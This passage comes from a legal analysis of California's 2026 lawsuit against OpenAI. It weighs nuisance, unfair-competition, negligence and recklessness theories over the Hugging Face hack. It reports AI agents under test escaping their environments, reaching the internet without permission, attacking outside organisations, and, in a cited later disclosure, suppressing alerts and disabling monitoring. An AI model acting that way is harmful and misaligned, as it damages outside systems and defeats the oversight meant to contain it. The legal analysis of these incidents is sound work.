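The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. But in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the sellers had misled. If OpenAI's assurances about testing misled a million customers, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. The claim about misleading the public may therefore lead to far larger penalties than the claim about the attack.

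### What California gains by pleading nuisance

The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, although the headline of Smalley's report mentions "recklessness". The state can use evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings without having to prove recklessness as an element. The table compares the state's two claims with the two fault-based tests.

| Claim | What OpenAI must have known | What harm the plaintiff must show | Main result |
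|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness (criminal) | That the risk was substantial | Whatever the offence specifies | Conviction |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a careful company would have known | Injury to a particular person or company | Damages |
| Unfair competition | Nothing, if its statements were likely to deceive the public | No individual injury, when the state sues | Injunction, repayment and penalties |
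| Public nuisance | Disputed | Substantial interference with a right the public shares | An order to end the danger |

A public nuisance claim also fits the state's purpose, because a judge who finds a nuisance can order OpenAI to remove the source of the danger before it injures anyone else. A damages award would compensate Hugging Face for the July attack but would not make OpenAI change its next round of tests.

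The claim still requires weighing risks and benefits. California courts require the interference to be unreasonable, and they judge this mainly by comparing the gravity of the harm with the social utility of the defendant's conduct. This resembles asking whether a risk is justifiable, but it is easier for the state, which needs to prove its case only on the balance of the evidence and does not have to show a gross deviation.

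A public nuisance claim sometimes also requires proof of what the defendant knew. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court made former sellers of lead paint pay towards removing it from homes, but only because they had known of the danger when they promoted the paint for indoor use. OpenAI could argue that the same requirement protects it. The state could answer that the paint companies had sold their product decades earlier, whereas OpenAI still runs its tests and can change them.

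Because of that difference, nuisance law fits this case better than it fits Florida's suit over ChatGPT. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled the pills after selling them. OpenAI's testing is more like a factory leaking fumes into the neighbourhood, which is the kind of case courts developed nuisance law to handle. A company that harms outsiders before releasing a model also has fewer people to share the blame with.

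OpenAI's best answer may be that a break-in at one company is a private wrong, like a burglary, rather than an interference with a right the public shares. That is plausible for Hugging Face alone, but weaker for a series of intrusions that included a repository many programs depend on and a foundation that runs public encyclopedias. California says that anything connected to the internet could be next. That may be true, but the same could be said of any careless company with powerful hacking tools.

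OpenAI could also say that it has already fixed the problem. It has announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. But Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports a later disclosure cited in the complaint. In early October, more than two months after the attack, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That would give a judge good reason to doubt that the danger was over.

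### Whether a shared problem is an excuse

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for finding and disclosing similar behaviour.

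The factual part of this reply seems right. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. But it also reports that OpenAI had recorded the most such incidents, and that experts considered some of them especially troubling.

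If four well-funded companies all failed to contain their models, that could help OpenAI, because perhaps no reasonable precaution would have worked, and Hand's formula does not require a precaution that does nothing. But the companies may have failed because they all took the same shortcut. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. The tugboat owners without radios had also followed their industry's practice.

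The same fact can count against OpenAI, because if every lab has identified a danger, OpenAI knew about it too. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so those disclosures cannot show what OpenAI knew in June, though older evidence can. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at working around restrictions, and OpenAI's own account mentions research from a decade ago on AI systems that exploit flaws in their scoring. Neither is as specific as a report that agents under test had hacked an outside organisation, but together they make it hard to call the behaviour a complete surprise.

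Pusateri's list of improvements is a better argument about OpenAI's future conduct than about its conduct in July. California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. By the same logic, precautions OpenAI took only after the attack should not count much in its favor when its earlier conduct is judged.

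### What OpenAI knew before July

A recklessness case would depend on the weeks before the attack. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own reports.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Top executives |
| Late May | Agents communicated without permission and reached the internet | An internal team |
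| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and then resumed testing | The leaders handling the incident |
| 8–13 July | Agents escaped again and attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes the employees' warning. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Pusateri responded that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously.

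Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicts that this report will be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit, compares it to the Pinto scandal and expects high punitive damages. The caption of California's complaint does not mention punitive damages, but Hugging Face could seek them in its own suit. They have become harder to win since the Pinto verdict. Conscious disregard of other people's safety must now also be "despicable", the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, and an officer, director or managing agent must have been at fault.

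The warning to executives would help with that last requirement, but it may have been too general. The employees complained about poor monitoring, and a manager can know that this precaution is missing without expecting hundreds of agents to attack another company. The team that saw agents reach the internet in late May had much more specific knowledge, but OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident.

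This resembles the earlier example of a company in which one employee knows about a danger and another knows that the filter fails. Executives knew the monitoring was weak, one team knew agents had got online, and on-call staff knew of suspicious activity. If a court combined this knowledge, OpenAI would have been aware of a serious risk by the end of June. If the court looked only at senior officers, the case would depend on whether anyone had reported the May and June findings to them. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That admission supports negligence better than recklessness, because it suggests that staff failed to understand the signals, not that they understood and disregarded them.

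The strongest evidence of awareness is the decision to resume testing after 5 July. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had caused enough trouble to count as a security incident. But it had also made repairs, which is evidence that it did not disregard the problem. A prosecutor would have to show that someone realised the repairs were inadequate or that nobody had checked them.

### Whether any criminal offence would fit

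Even proof of recklessness might not lead to a conviction, because few offences fit these facts. Manslaughter doesn't apply, since nobody is known to have died or been injured. California has no general offence of reckless endangerment, and in a state that does, a prosecutor would have to show a danger to life. To argue that the agent might have broken into a hospital instead of an AI company, the prosecutor would have to give the jury evidence that this was a real possibility.

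The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to recklessly damage a computer, but only if the offender intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Recklessness about the access is not enough. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents reasoned about doing so, and some noted that it was probably unauthorised, but an AI agent is not a legal person. Courts have not decided whether an agent's purpose can count as its developer's intent.

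### What repeated incidents add

The 80 losses of control resemble the roughly thirty warnings in *People v. Knoller*, but the dog owner in that case knew about each threatening incident when it happened. OpenAI found some of its incidents only by searching old records after July. The incidents it found that way can't be used to show that it was aware of the risk before the attack, but they do count as notice for any test it runs now.

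A simple calculation shows how much notice each escape gives. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its test environment is sound, with a 1% risk of an escape each month, and a 10% chance that the environment is leaky, with a 50% risk. After one escape, the chance that it is leaky rises to

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 85%.

Suppose also that an escape does $5 million of harm to other people on average, and that live monitoring would prevent nine in ten escapes and cost $500,000 a month.

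| Escapes so far | Chance the environment is leaky | Chance of an escape next month | Expected harm that monitoring would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | $0.27 million |
| One | 85% | 43% | $1.9 million |
| Two | 99.6% | 50% | $2.2 million |

Under the Carroll Towing formula, the company may go without monitoring before the first escape but not after it. Later escapes barely change the estimated probability of an escape. But by the eightieth, the company would have no innocent explanation left for failing to act, which matters more for recklessness than the exact probability.

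The calculation assumes that the company changes nothing between escapes. A good repair after each incident would lower the risk again and leave the company in a much better position than its total of 80 suggests. But a failed repair is evidence that a similar one may also fail. OpenAI resumed testing after its July repairs, and agents were online again by 8 July. If it made a similar repair now and resumed testing without checking whether the repair worked, it could hardly claim that it expected the environment to hold. OpenAI has itself called the attack a "warning shot", and a plaintiff in a case about a later escape would quote that phrase.

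### Whether research could justify the risk

OpenAI had a real reason to remove some safeguards. It runs these tests to find out what its models can do and which protections they need before release, and a model that refused every request to hack would score zero however capable it was. A developer that never ran such tests would release models without knowing how dangerous they were, which could harm the public much more than a contained experiment.

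But that reason applies only to safeguards that would spoil the measurement. Cutting off the internet, watching the agents and stopping the test when one escapes would not make the model look less capable. So under Ohlhausen's approach, OpenAI could count only the extra cost and delay of those precautions, not the benefits of the test as a whole. In the example above, these come to $500,000 a month.

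OpenAI may reply that perfect isolation is impossible. The agents needed access to some software packages, and they exploited flaws that nobody had known about. A jury might accept that explanation for the first escape, but it would not explain why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, when stopping it would have meant losing a few days of work.

The benefit is also smaller than it first appears, because the model that led the attack was never going to reach the public. No release depended on its score, though the result may still have shown what later models could do. If executives refused better monitoring to release on time, as the two employees say, their reason was mostly commercial, like the alleged rush to launch GPT-4o before Google's announcement. The refusal still might not be a gross deviation, since in the example monitoring saves only about four times its cost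 after one escape. A prosecutor would have a stronger case by arguing that an insecure test environment might one day let a far more capable model escape, which would cause much more than $5 million in harm.

### Other states and later developments

In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from OpenAI about the attack, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. The mistake would matter in a product-liability suit but not in one for negligence or nuisance.

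Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Florida cites the attack in its motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models. Separately, at least eight states had sued the company by November over harm to ChatGPT users.

Bonta wrote in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). That phrase comes close to describing recklessness, and internal messages from May and June could show whether it is accurate. If they show that a senior manager understood that agents had reached the internet and kept the test running to meet a deadline, Hugging Face would have a serious claim for punitive damages. California could still win on nuisance and unfair competition if the messages show only that several teams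 each missed part of the problem.
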